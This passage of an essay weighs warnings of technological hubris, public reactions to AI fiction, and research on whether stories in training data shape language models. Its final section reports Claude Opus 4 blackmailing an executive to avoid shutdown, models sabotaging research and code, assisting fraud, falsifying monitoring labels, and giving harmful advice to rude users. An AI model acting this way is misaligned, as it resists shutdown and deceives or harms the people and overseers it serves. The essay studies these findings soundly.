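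The rate at which warnings prove false depends on how the unsettled cases turn out, so it isn't simply 4 in 88. If we take a third of the cases as 29, there were 29 real risks, 29 unsettled ones and 4 false alarms. False alarms make up about 6% of these 62 cases if every unsettled risk is real, and 53% if none is. At least one unsettled risk now looks less likely to be real. Hansen and Tickner listed mobile phones and brain cancer as unsettled, and in 2024 a review for the World Health Organization found no link, even after ten years or more of use.

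The study's critics also dispute the third of cases that it counts as real risks. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that its criteria can classify even nonexistent risks as real, for example by treating a regulator's deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values. Hansen and Tickner count acid rain as a real risk because it damaged some mountain spruce and fir forests, though most American forests turned out to be unharmed. An optimist could fairly say that this was much less damage than people had feared.

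The definition of a false alarm also leaves out some serious mistakes. Many British parents refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine after a small study in 1998 suggested a link with autism. Large studies found no link, but the case doesn't count as a false alarm because no government had restricted the vaccine. The researchers also did not ask which of the 88 warnings accused anyone of hubris, so their results cannot be used to fill in the table.

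### Apocalypses that did not arrive

Ben Landau-Taylor gives the optimists' reading of past warnings in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in Palladium in April 2026. He finds no popular fear that technology would destroy civilisation until after the First World War. Since then, he says, people have expected civilisation to end because of bombers, radioactive fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, pollution, global warming and now AI. In his account, careful thinkers first show that a disaster is possible in principle. Others then vividly describe it happening soon, with much looser arguments, and activists and film-makers drop the remaining caveats. After waiting twenty or thirty years, the public loses interest.

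Some past warnings were false alarms. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted mass starvation in the 1970s, but food became more plentiful. The false alarm also did harm, because fear of overpopulation helped to justify a campaign in which India sterilised more than six million men in 1976, many of them under pressure.

Other warnings on the list look false partly because people believed them and acted. Landau-Taylor writes that the normal operation of industry was able to solve the problem of pollution, but he also writes that most wealthy countries mandated the cleaner equipment and that manufacturers replaced CFCs. Without a mandate, a factory does not normally pay for a filter to protect the next town from its smoke. Scientists observed damage to the ozone layer before governments acted, so we can tell that this disaster was prevented rather than imaginary. Nobody ever observed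 the predicted harm from recombinant DNA, even after the rules ended.

Landau-Taylor also judges predictions by a strict standard. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin said that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. It did not. According to Palladium's essay, the Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's people, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War. Yet Baldwin was right that bombers would attack cities. If the government had dismissed his warning, it would not have moved some 1.5 million people, most of them children, out of British cities in September 1939.

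His case against nuclear winter is mixed. The theory is that soot from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere, block sunlight and ruin harvests. He notes that smoke from the Kuwaiti oil fires of 1991 did not rise as predicted, and that smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 cleared faster than the models implied. But the Canadian smoke also rose from about 12 to 23 kilometres as the sun heated its soot, and the theory depends most on this kind of rise.

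Landau-Taylor concedes that technology's power to destroy keeps growing, and that people should judge each prediction on its technical merits. On AI, he asks for a complete argument with no critical step missing. That is a fair demand to make of someone who claims to know that disaster is coming, but too strict a condition for taking any precautions. Berg had no complete argument either when he called for a pause in 1974, and the short pause had few downsides.

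### What survival proves

Landau-Taylor's record of survival has the same weakness as Pinker's, because only survivors can compile it. Philosophers disagree about how serious this is. Suppose 100 civilisations build a technology with a 1% chance of destroying them, and another 100 build one with a 50% chance. About 99 of the first group and 50 of the second survive. A survivor who doesn't know which kind of technology their ancestors built might reason that 99 of the 149 surviving civilisations built the safer kind, and so become more confident that their own did, going from 50% to about 66%.

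Others would say the probability should stay at 50%, because you could not have found yourself in a civilisation that no longer exists. Even on the more generous view, there is a one in three chance that your ancestors survived the equivalent of a coin toss.

Near misses are better evidence of risk than the absence of catastrophe, because people survive to examine them. In 1961, a US bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and both bombs fell. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. These incidents would be surprising if nuclear weapons were as safe as their long record without a global catastrophe suggests.

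### What an accusation of hubris is worth

Nobody has measured how often critics warn of hubris over harmful and harmless technologies, but invented figures show why the difference between the two rates matters. If 100 of every 1,000 new technologies do serious harm, an assessor who knows nothing else about a technology should put its risk at 10%. If critics warn of hubris over 80% of the harmful technologies and 60% of the harmless ones, their warnings cover 80 harmful technologies and 540 harmless ones. About 13% of those 620 are harmful, so a warning raises the estimate by only three percentage points, even though critics warned about most of the harmful technologies.

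Now suppose that critics name a specific mechanism of harm for 60% of the harmful technologies and 15% of the harmless ones. They would then warn about 60 harmful technologies and 135 harmless ones, so the estimated chance that a technology they warn about is harmful rises to about 31% (60 ÷ 195). These critics miss more of the harmful technologies than the first group, but their warnings are stronger evidence of harm because they warn about fewer harmless ones.

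If critics make both complaints about the same technology, and the two are independent, the estimate rises only a little further, to about 37% (48 ÷ 129). They are probably not independent, because a person who has found a mechanism is more likely to call the makers reckless. The accusation would therefore add even less to the estimate.

A 31% chance still means the warning is wrong more than two times in three. Whether to act on it depends on the other terms in the earlier formula, especially the size of the harm and what the precaution gives up. Using a weakened strain of bacteria, for example, is worthwhile at a much lower probability of harm than giving up genetic engineering would be.

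Warnings that name a mechanism of harm can also be poorly founded. Opponents of recombinant DNA research proposed several mechanisms, some of which came from a popular thriller, *The Andromeda Strain*. But scientists can test a proposed mechanism, whereas no experiment could have shown whether the research offended against evolutionary wisdom. In the late 1970s, researchers in a high-security laboratory in Maryland put the genes of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and fed the bacteria to mice. None of the mice became infected.

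## How stories of hubris affect people's judgement of AI

Some of the dangers that people feared from recombinant DNA came from a thriller, and many people now see a dangerous AI in a film long before they read an argument about one. Stories of overreaching inventors might distort the debate before anyone has offered evidence, or they might help people notice a danger they would otherwise miss. Psychologists and political scientists have tested parts of both claims, mostly on Americans who answer online surveys.

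### Fictional evidence

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) complained that more than half the time, when he tried to discuss advanced AI, people first mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He thought they treated the nuclear war in the *Terminator* series as a historical case, as if it had happened on another planet and might happen again here. He did not think they took the films as prophecy, since nobody hid in a shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the war in the series. A scriptwriter invented the war, so it is not evidence of what machines do.

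Fiction also distorts people's picture of the future in a predictable direction, which Nick Bostrom calls good-story bias. In a passage from *Existential Risks* (2002) that Yudkowsky quotes, Bostrom asks when readers last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning. Such an ending may be much more probable than a human victory over robot warriors, but it would not be much fun to watch. A screenwriter needs a hero who has a chance of winning and a struggle that lasts about two hours. People who judge what is plausible from films may therefore expect to have warning of a danger and a chance to fight it, so the bias can make them too calm as well as too frightened.

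Details can also make a story seem more plausible while making it less probable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations that year. The second group gave the higher estimate, although both events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone.

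The same arithmetic applies to films about AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 5% chance of an AI system causing a catastrophe, and that 20% of these catastrophes involve a military system, 10% of those involve robot soldiers, and 25% of those lead to a long war that humans might win. The chance of a film plot with all these details is then 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.25, or 1 in 4,000. If an optimist proved this plot impossible, the estimated chance of a catastrophe would fall only from 5% to 4.975%.

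Some experts think the familiar stories draw attention to the wrong dangers. A humanities scholar interviewed in 2022 for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* says that vivid thought experiments make superintelligence very easy to talk about, but that this does not make it the greatest risk. That is right, but being easy to talk about is also no evidence that the risk is small.

### Stories as a source of hypotheses

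Yudkowsky's essay also contains an argument that could help defend stories. He argues that when a question has a huge number of possible answers, the hardest part is finding one that deserves to be tested. He uses this against *The Matrix*, because nobody had any reason to single out its plot from all the other possibilities. But a writer who has thought carefully about a technology may identify a possibility that specialists have missed.

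H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in his novel *The World Set Free* (1914). The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932, and the next year he thought of the nuclear chain reaction that would make such bombs possible. He assigned his patent on the idea to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, and later said he knew what it would mean because he had read Wells. Wells got the details wrong, since his bombs go on exploding for years and an airman drops them by hand. Szilard took the general idea from the novel and worked out the physics himself.

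Stories also give people a shared vocabulary. Someone who mentions King Midas can convey the problem of a badly stated goal in two words. This works less well with Frankenstein, because readers disagree about what Victor did wrong.

A simple way to check an argument that uses a story is to remove the story and see what support remains. Wiener's argument about feedback passes, because his example of a bottle factory going bankrupt supports it without the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice. An argument that robots will revolt because they do so in *R.U.R.* has no support without the play.

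### Aversion to playing God

Psychologists have since tried to measure the objection to "playing God" that Dworkin tried to explain. Waytz and Young (2019), in *Aversion to playing God and moral condemnation of technology and science*, ran seven studies with American volunteers. In one, 82 people rated how far each of 19 scientific procedures, such as human cloning, involved playing God, while another 82 rated how morally acceptable the procedures were. The more a procedure seemed like playing God to the first group, the less acceptable the second group tended to find it, with a correlation of −0.50 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 no relationship).

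When 365 people made both judgements, the correlation was −0.45 for genetically modified food, −0.43 for vaccinating children and −0.25 for armed drones. Vaccines have saved millions of children, so the vaccine result is a reason not to trust the aversion to playing God. This aversion may also affect charitable giving. Another 306 volunteers divided 30 cents between two charities that fight vitamin A deficiency, one of which used genetically modified rice. People with a stronger aversion to playing God gave relatively less to the rice charity, although the researchers had told everyone that its method was better. The link was weak (standardised coefficient −0.13).

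Haldane argued that inventions seem sacrilegious mainly because they are new, and one of the studies supports him. In it, 494 people read short descriptions of an established procedure with known risks and a new procedure that reduced those risks. On seven-point scales, they rated the new, safer procedure as slightly more like playing God (3.36 against 3.09) and slightly less acceptable (5.08 against 5.26), though on average they found both acceptable.

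In the last study, some volunteers wrote about a time when they or somebody else had played God, and others wrote about cooking a meal. Those who wrote about playing God then judged scientific practices more acceptable, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Their examples included having a baby, running a small business and deciding which garden insects to kill. Waytz and Young left out people who could think of no example, which removed many more from the playing-God groups than from the cooking group, but they report that this did not account for the result. Most of Waytz and Young's own examples came from biology and medicine, so the findings may not carry over to chatbots, which few people now regard as new.

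### Killer robots

Campaigners for a treaty against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, call them "killer robots". Their opponents accuse them of using Hollywood to frighten the public. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested the accusation on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and published the results in 2018. They explain in Good Authority that they compared attitudes to "autonomous weapons" and "killer robots". They also asked half the sample which science-fiction films and programmes they had seen, and then about the weapons. They asked the other half the same questions in the reverse order.

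Neither the name nor the reminder of films made a significant difference across the whole sample. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder strengthened their opposition. Carpenter had concluded from an earlier survey that campaigners were voicing a fear the public already had rather than creating it.

The researchers could control the order of the questions but not how many films people had watched, and people who already distrust machines may enjoy films about machines that kill. The lack of an overall effect is also hard to interpret. Almost everyone in the sample had grown up with such films, and there is no comparable group of Americans who have never heard of the Terminator, so the experiment could measure only the effect of a reminder.

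Fiction can affect political judgement in other areas. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The stories did not reduce people's trust in politics, although many commentators had expected them to.

### Extinction headlines and present harms

Ball and other critics fear that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms that AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 from Britain and the rest from the United States. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms, such as bias and misinformation,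 or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one experiment and 0.25 in another. In the second experiment, readers of the extinction headlines also rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict. But that difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the large number of tests, and in the third experiment readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact 0.11 points higher. In every group, people thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

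This is good evidence against the simple version of the critics' claim. It does not rule out a slower effect, because participants saw the headlines only once and answered straight away. Survey respondents can also tick "very worried" for two problems, whereas a newspaper that puts extinction on its front page has to move another story to the inside pages.

### Messages about AI since 2025

Stories turn machines into characters, and many critics think that human-like language alone misleads people about AI. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave Americans seven or eight pages to read about language models or recommendation systems. Some versions described how a model "thinks", and others described its mechanisms. Among the 815 participants who passed a reading test, the wording made little or no difference to most of their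 opinions.

The content of a text had more effect. After a separate group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less faith in safety testing. Hou and colleagues could not tell whether these readers had become more worried about losing control of AI, even though that was close to the subject of the articles. A larger group might have given a clearer answer.

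Other researchers have found that one-sided articles can shift opinion of AI in either direction, so any concern that stories of hubris manipulate people also applies to stories of progress. In an experiment with about 3,000 Americans in May 2024, an article of about 400 words on AI's risks lowered ratings of its future effects by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, and a similar article on its benefits raised them by 0.4. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found that positive messages about AI and the environment reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidies.

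A live discussion can have a larger effect, at least on people who choose to attend one. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard. The audience's median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70% afterwards. Those who knew least about the subject beforehand changed their minds the most. It is unclear from this whether they learned something true or simply heard a persuasive speaker. An audience that starts at 50% is also not typical of the public.

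Warnings about extinction seem to work poorly in political campaigns. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,063 Americans to pick the most and least compelling messages about AI from sets of four. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death and find it hard to relate to a disaster unlike anything they have experienced. The researchers work for organisations that want the public to demand regulation, so they were looking for messages that would move people to act. A message can do that without describing the largest risk, and the method shows only how the messages rank against each other.

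FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a different approach, which starts with a plain definition. In a pilot survey of 250 people, some described AI as a sentient, autonomous being before they had read anything. Reading that AI is a computer process for finding patterns in large amounts of data improved scores on a test of understanding. But a plain definition can mislead people too. The test treated "AI can think and reason just like humans" as a misconception, and the definition gives little idea of a system that proves theorems or carries out a freelance project.

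### Frankenstein as a category of news

Media researchers have a standard category for stories of hubris. In 1989 the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani published a study of how American journalists and cartoonists had presented nuclear power since 1945. The frames they identified included "progress" and "runaway", in which nuclear power resembles a genie that nobody can put back in the bottle or a Frankenstein's monster that may turn on its creator. A third frame, the "devil's bargain", is essentially Faust's, with cheap electricity now and terrible consequences later.

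The communication scholar Matthew Nisbet and others later adapted the list to science in general. One of their categories, "Pandora's box/Frankenstein's monster/runaway science", includes both calls for precaution against possible catastrophe and fatalism, the belief that nobody can change course anymore. Calls for precaution give readers a reason to act, but fatalism doesn't, so a count of Frankenstein frames can't show whether the coverage encouraged people to act.

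Such frames do not dominate AI news in the available counts. Chuan and colleagues (2019) found that five big American newspapers had discussed AI's benefits more often than its risks over roughly the previous decade. Nguyen and Hekman (2024) used software to sort thousands of articles from 2010 to 2021 in *The New York Times*, *The Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo*. Over time, the articles focused less on AI as a research topic or science fiction and more on its practical effects. Risks became more prominent, mostly disinformation, cybercrime, surveillance and bias. The counts stop before the public alarms of 2026, and coverage may have changed a good deal since.

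The Pandora's box frame has also had little effect on support for developing AI when people read it in a single sentence. When American researchers told people that AI "could spell the end of humanity", 55% supported developing it, compared with 58% of those who read no message and 59% of those who read that it could improve lives.

The public's images of AI are more varied than those in the films. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected metaphors for AI from more than 12,000 Americans in 2023 and 2024 for *From tools to thieves*. As the title suggests, some saw AI as a useful tool and others as something that steals people's work. The second view is a complaint about ownership rather than hubris.

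### Differences between countries

In 2019 Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal reported on an early survey that tried to measure reactions to the stories directly. They had described four common hopes for AI and the four matching fears to 1,078 people in Britain. One hope was a life of ease, and the matching fear was that people would become obsolete. Only two of the eight scenarios, an easier life and a longer one, caused more excitement than concern. Most people had not yet used a chatbot, so the survey recorded reactions to an imagined technology.

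Newer surveys still find mixed feelings about AI. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) reports that the 2,519 American adults it surveyed in October 2025 saw both risks and benefits, much as in its 2022 survey. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, in which 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Respondents worried about AI's effects on relationships (60%) and jobs (57%), but ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem.

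The differences are larger across a wider range of countries. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of people in China said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI. About half of Americans and Italians were more concerned, compared with 16% of South Koreans.

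East Asian audiences also see stories about threatening machines. Hollywood films are popular almost everywhere, and *The Wandering Earth* (2019), one of China's most successful films, has a red-eyed computer that is prepared to abandon the planet. This weakens the popular explanation that Western audiences grew up with Frankenstein and the Terminator, while East Asian ones had friendly robots such as Astro Boy, the hero of a Japanese comic from 1952.

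Economic experience fits the figures somewhat better. Output per person in China has grown more than tenfold since 1990, and many older South Koreans remember poverty, so people in both countries have seen incomes rise as new technology arrived. Italy's output per person hardly grew in the first two decades of this century. The United States is an exception, because its economy has grown much faster than Italy's but its people are just as worried. This may be because the Americans who worry are those who have gained least, which averages would not show.

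Differences within countries also suggest that experience matters, since rich and poor people in the same country have mostly seen the same films. Trippenbach and colleagues report more concern among women and people on lower incomes. According to Social Europe's *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets*, another survey found women more negative than men in every country, perhaps because they are the main victims of deepfake pornography. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, experience, and innovation*, found that Americans' concern was related to whether they had used a chatbot and how much they trusted science. These are correlations, and nobody has yet separated the effect of stories from the effect of wages.

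People's answers also depend on what they think the question is about. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* argues that Americans who think of AI in their own daily lives mostly like it, while those who think of its effects on society are much more sceptical. A Chinese respondent who pictures a translation app and an American who pictures mass unemployment may give different answers without disagreeing.

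### Frankenstein in the European Parliament

The European Parliament also cited stories of artificial beings when it asked the European Commission for laws on robots. It passed the resolution on 16 February 2017 by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. The first recital (a statement of background) lists Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, the golem of Prague and Karel Čapek's robot as examples of people's fantasies about building intelligent machines.

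The four stories do not support a single policy. In Ovid's version of Pygmalion, a sculptor falls in love with his statue, Venus brings it to life, and they marry. A legislator cannot tell from these stories whether to expect a good outcome or a disaster from AI.

The resolution's most controversial proposal was that the Commission should consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for paying for the damage they cause. Fiction may have influenced this idea, since a robot that answers for its own acts is a familiar character. But the Parliament was also trying to solve the practical problem of who should pay when a machine that has learned from experience injures someone and no person has obviously made a mistake. Companies are already legal persons, and that idea did not depend on a myth.

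In 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics wrote an open letter objecting to the European Parliament's proposal to make some robots "electronic persons". They said the proposal overestimated what robots could do and reflected a view of robots "distorted by Science-Fiction". They also feared that manufacturers would use the new status to escape liability. That would resemble Frankenstein's abandonment of his creature. The Commission did not take up the idea, and in 2020 the Parliament asked for clarification that AI systems have no legal personality.

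The opening had little visible effect on the warnings in the resolution either. The first draft, from May 2016, said that AI might surpass human intellect within a few decades and challenge humanity's ability to control its creation and ensure its own survival. The adopted text kept the reference to Frankenstein but said only that AI might surpass human intellect in the long term.

One of the more practical suggestions in the European Parliament's resolution was that designers should build in "kill switches". The European Union's AI Act of 2024, which does not mention Frankenstein or the golem, requires that human overseers be able to interrupt high-risk systems with a "stop" button or something similar. Goethe's apprentice has no way to stop the broom he enchants, but factories had emergency stop buttons long before the resolution, so the requirement may not come from such stories.

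## How stories about AI affect the models trained on them

Companies train language models on text that includes the same stories and articles that influence people's opinions of AI. In a March 2025 essay, Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed "self-fulfilling misalignment", the possibility that models behave badly partly because they have learned from so many descriptions of AI behaving badly. If he is right to worry, warnings that machines will turn on their makers may make that slightly more likely.

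### How a model learns to act as an AI

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict how a text continues, which requires some grasp of how people behave. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, a model must account for what each of them knows and wants. It learns about AI characters in the same way, and the memorable ones, such as the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, often behave badly.

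Later training rewards the model for answering as a helpful assistant. On this account, that training selects and refines one of the many characters the model can already produce. In situations this training did not cover, the model may fall back on what an AI character would typically do.

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants. They wrote the start of its private reasoning themselves, including a remark about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". Its training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, but a machine that turns the world into them is a stock example in writing about runaway AI. The experiment suggests that the model drew on such writing to complete the sentence. It doesn't show that Claude had a secret goal, because the researchers' opening words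 required it to name one.

Plain statements can have the same effect as stories. In an earlier experiment, researchers trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it used German, although they had never shown it an example of Pangolin doing so. An essay arguing that AI systems will resist being switched off might therefore influence a model as much as a novel would. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains.

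Until 2026 most of the evidence was indirect. Turner told Transformer, in *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical", but noted that models' misbehaviour closely matches what safety researchers had predicted online. The researchers may have been right, they may find only what they look for, or the models may have learned the behaviour from their predictions. The third explanation has good support in one case. Anthropic reported that Claude 4 sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI during training, probably because it had learned from published transcripts of the company's research on deception.

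A science-fiction writer objected in a comment on the article that fictional machines have a good reason to resist being switched off, since a machine cannot achieve any goal once it is off. A capable enough system might work this out without having read any fiction, so the danger would remain even without the stories.

### Four versions of a small model

The first controlled test came in January 2026, when Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), small by current standards. One version learned from ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out text about AI using a list of forbidden terms, which removed about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% more in machine-written documents, which described AI systems misbehaving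 for one version and behaving well for the other. These documents included news articles, research papers and textbook chapters as well as science fiction.

The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. The added documents covered situations like those in the main questions, but the researchers wrote none for a second, held-out set. The last column of the table gives results on the main questions for models that were further trained as assistants and instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

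| Training text | Misaligned choices, main questions | Misaligned choices, held-out questions | Main questions after later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Good examples had by far the largest effect, which extended to questions for which the researchers had written no documents. The bad examples had little effect at first, but after later training, the model that had learned from them did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that sees a lot of bad behaviour early in training may represent that behaviour more clearly, making it easier for later training to suppress.

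Timing seems to matter, though. When the researchers added the bad examples only in the last tenth or so of pretraining, misaligned choices on the main questions rose to 67%. After later training they were still at 42%, against 34% for the ordinary model. These results are better evidence that bad examples can do harm than the 51% in the table, because a model that guessed would choose the misaligned action half the time. The 45% and 51% may therefore partly reflect a small model's poor understanding of the questions.

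The experiment cannot show how much of the effect comes from stories of hubris, because the filter removed technical writing about AI safety and ordinary discussion of AI as well as fiction. Fiction also worked poorly as a remedy. The researchers rewrote out-of-copyright novels to include kindly AI characters, such as a steadfast AI companion for Huckleberry Finn, but these helped much less than the documents about high-stakes decisions. Most of a novel is about other things, and Huckleberry Finn's companion presumably never faced a high-stakes decision such as how to design its own successor.

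The models were too small for realistic tasks, so Tice and colleagues measured which of two written answers they tended to choose, not how they would act with access to a company's computers. Choices and actions can be very different. A person who ticks "return the wallet" in a questionnaire may still keep one found in the street. Conventional training can also produce low misalignment scores. OLMo 2, an open model of similar size trained without the added documents, made misaligned choices on about 8% of the main questions when given the same instruction, though its training differed in many other ways.

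### Claude and the blackmail test

Anthropic studied larger models and more realistic behaviour. In a test from 2025, Claude Opus 4 managed the email of an invented company and discovered both that an executive was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. It blackmailed him in up to 96% of trials. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

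1. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had accidentally rewarded such behaviour.
2. Claude had generalised badly from some other part of its later training, such as the part that teaches it skills.
3. The safety training had gaps, and in those gaps Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

Kutasov and colleagues favour the third explanation. Almost all of the safety training consisted of conversations, whereas in the test Claude was using tools and acting alone. When the researchers continued the later training, Claude's behaviour improved, which is evidence that this training was not causing the problem. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers infer that the safety training had tied good behaviour to the character called Claude, and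 that a different name weakened its influence.

The researchers then tried to change what the model expected of AI characters. They took a model that had finished only pretraining and trained it on about 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) of fiction about admirable AI. Misconduct fell significantly, even though the stories did not mention blackmail. In a larger experiment, they combined such stories with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

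Training also worked better when the examples gave reasons. Training Claude directly on thousands of scenarios in which an assistant resists a similar temptation reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Fiction may have worked better here than in Tice's experiment partly because a narrator can describe why a character refuses. The models were also much larger, which may explain some of the difference. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know exactly what a story needs to work.

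This evidence does not establish that science fiction caused the blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues write that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction, but they did not train a version without science fiction and compare the two. The success of the good stories doesn't settle the question either, because a remedy can work even if its absence didn't cause the problem.

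Later Claude models scored zero or close to zero on the blackmail test, but the pretraining data for some of them may have included descriptions of the test. Good behaviour in one test also doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described cases in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels used for monitoring AI.

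### How the press reported it

Many journalists reported the inference as a discovery. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) said the company had traced the behaviour to science fiction and that "Claude did what the stories said it would do", though later in the article it doubted whether the explanation was complete. Anthropic encouraged this reading. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats* quotes a post in which the company said it believed the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". This claim is firmer than the one in the technical account, and internet text is a broader category than science fiction.

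In October 2026 Silicon Canals corrected one of its articles, which had called science fiction a proven cause. It pointed out that Anthropic's research gives no basis for blaming novelists.

Some people used the finding against those who warn about AI. *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail people from "evil" AI stories online* (Thubron, 2026) reports that Elon Musk joked, "So it was Yud's fault?", meaning Eliezer Yudkowsky, and then added that it might be his own fault too. But if the finding is true, the model learned blackmail from old novels without anyone intending it, so the company did not control what its training produced. That would support Yudkowsky's charge of lost control.

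### Later experiments

No independent team seems to have repeated either study exactly, but three papers from September 2026 tested related ideas. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used models with up to 110 billion parameters. They trained one on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who choose trading ships according to a fair-minded charter, even when another ship would be cheaper. They then gave it 8,192 practice examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

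The effect was fragile. When the researchers changed just 164 of the practice examples to favour profit, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time, although it still endorsed the charter in conversation. This weakens the case for making AI safe by training it on morally improving texts. But documents favouring profit also lost much of their influence after a few contrary examples, so ordinary later training may weaken the influence of sinister stories too. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* makes a similar argument, accepting the basic idea but holding that the effect usually needs very prominent text and little later training to counteract it.

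Stories can influence a model even if they contain no AI. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes training GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, a helpful character starts giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. Frankenstein's creature, who is benevolent until people mistreat him, follows much the same pattern. In other experiments, the model picked up habits more readily from helpful characters than from dismissive ones, apparently because the helpful ones resembled the assistant it had learned to be. Filtering every story about robots out of the training data would leave all these human examples. However, the researchers trained the finished model on a concentrated set of stories, whereas a novel is a tiny part of pretraining data.

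Descriptions of misbehaving AI can even reduce misbehaviour. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), O'Brien, Young and colleagues trained a model on documents saying that AI systems may behave badly in a special research setting, marked with an invented word, but behave well everywhere else. They then taught it to give dangerous advice in that setting. Outside the setting, it gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model trained without the documents. The method did not work reliably on a smaller and a larger model, and a simpler method, telling the model during training to give bad advice, did at least as well. Still, the result suggests that how a text explains bad behaviour can matter as much as the behaviour it describes.

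### Whether to stop writing warnings

A warning about AI could raise *p*, the probability of harm in the earlier formula, by influencing models, and could also lower it by making people more careful. The first effect is probably very small for any one essay, which adds a few thousand words to a training set of trillions. Companies can also filter out the essay if it turns out to matter. If a writer who accepts the idea of self-fulfilling misalignment decides to say nothing, human readers lose whatever they would have learned from the essay.

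In Tice's experiment, adding good examples also worked much better than removing text about AI, as models made misaligned choices 9% of the time rather than 31%. The additions lowered average scores on general ability tests by two to four percentage points, a modest drawback if the effect holds in larger models. Finn (2026), in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, likewise wants to improve the stories that models learn from.

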